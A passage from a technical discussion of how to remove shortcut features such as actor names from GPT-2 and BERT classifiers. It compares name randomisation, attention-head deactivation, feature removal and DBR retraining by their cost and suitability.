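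Drawing the names only once is not quite enough. Suppose 1,000 names are shared among 10,000 reviews, so that each appears in ten. By chance, about 11% of the names would have at least eight of their ten reviews in the same class. Each of those names would appear in 0.1% of the reviews and have a purity of at least 80%. Eshuijs and colleagues found that a shortcut with that frequency and 80% purity still lowered accuracy by 4 points. The problem is easy to avoid by drawing new names in every pass through the data or by using each name equally often in positive and negative reviews.

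The new data should contradict the shortcut. Muhumuza and Kalenzi trained all the layers of their image transformer for a further 15 passes on ordinary X-rays with the corner text left in, so nothing in the data discouraged the shortcut. Head 8.10 had favoured the corner in 123 images, and after this training it still did in 121 of them. They used only 200 images and again measured attention, not diagnoses. They propose training on X-rays without the text as the decisive comparison, but have not done so.

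We can only infer how much randomising actors' names would help. It should bring ACAC close to zero for associations that come from the training reviews. Some of what GPT-2 learned about famous actors in pretraining may remain, although training on each name equally often with both labels would push the classifier somewhat towards ignoring that too. The same ACAC test would measure the benefit, and repeating it with names that never appeared in training would provide a further check.

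Randomisation only works when someone knows the type of shortcut and can swap it without changing the text's meaning. Names, dates and many numbers can be swapped this way. A rating such as "4/10" can't, because it reflects the reviewer's opinion and a random one would make the review contradict itself. A shortcut that consists of a topic or a style can't be swapped either, because there is no particular word or phrase to replace.

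### Which method to use

Saving computation is a fairly weak reason to choose deactivation over retraining, at least for a small model. Path patching on 200 reviews in GPT-2 small takes about 31,600 forward passes, or 158 per review, with one for each of the 156 components and two for the stored runs. One pass of training over ActorCorr's 24,862 reviews takes about as much computation as 75,000 forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward pass. Anyone with enough computing power for the search could therefore also retrain the model for a few passes. The difference is much greater for a large model, where training also needs far more memory and HTA can replace most of the search with one forward pass per text.

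| Method | What it requires | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head deactivation | Weights and texts with the shortcut | Search for heads | A known shortcut in a few heads that do little else |
| Feature removal | Weights, plus changes to activations at run time | Training an autoencoder | A shortcut that shares its heads with useful work |
| DBR | Weights and training data | Two full training runs (12 passes each for BERT) | Frequent shortcuts that nobody has identified |
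| Randomised names | Weights, training data and a tagger | One training run | A known, replaceable shortcut, however widely it is spread |

For a GPT-2 classifier whose training data are available, retraining with randomised names is the better permanent repair. It doesn't depend on finding the right heads, and redundancy and self-repair can't undo it. Deactivation is preferable when the training data are missing or private, when retraining would mean repeating an expensive approval process, or when a model in use needs a quick correction. It is also easy to reverse, and can serve as a stopgap while the new model trains.

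Feature removal makes sense mainly where a suitable autoencoder already exists, because training one for a single shortcut would usually take more work than retraining a small classifier. DBR is worth trying when a model does badly on new data and attribution doesn't identify a single cause. It penalizes legitimate evidence, so it is a poor choice once the shortcut is known.

Someone who can only send texts to a model and read its answers can't use any of these methods, but can still replace each actor's name with several random ones and average the predictions. This takes several runs per review and works only for names the tagger finds.
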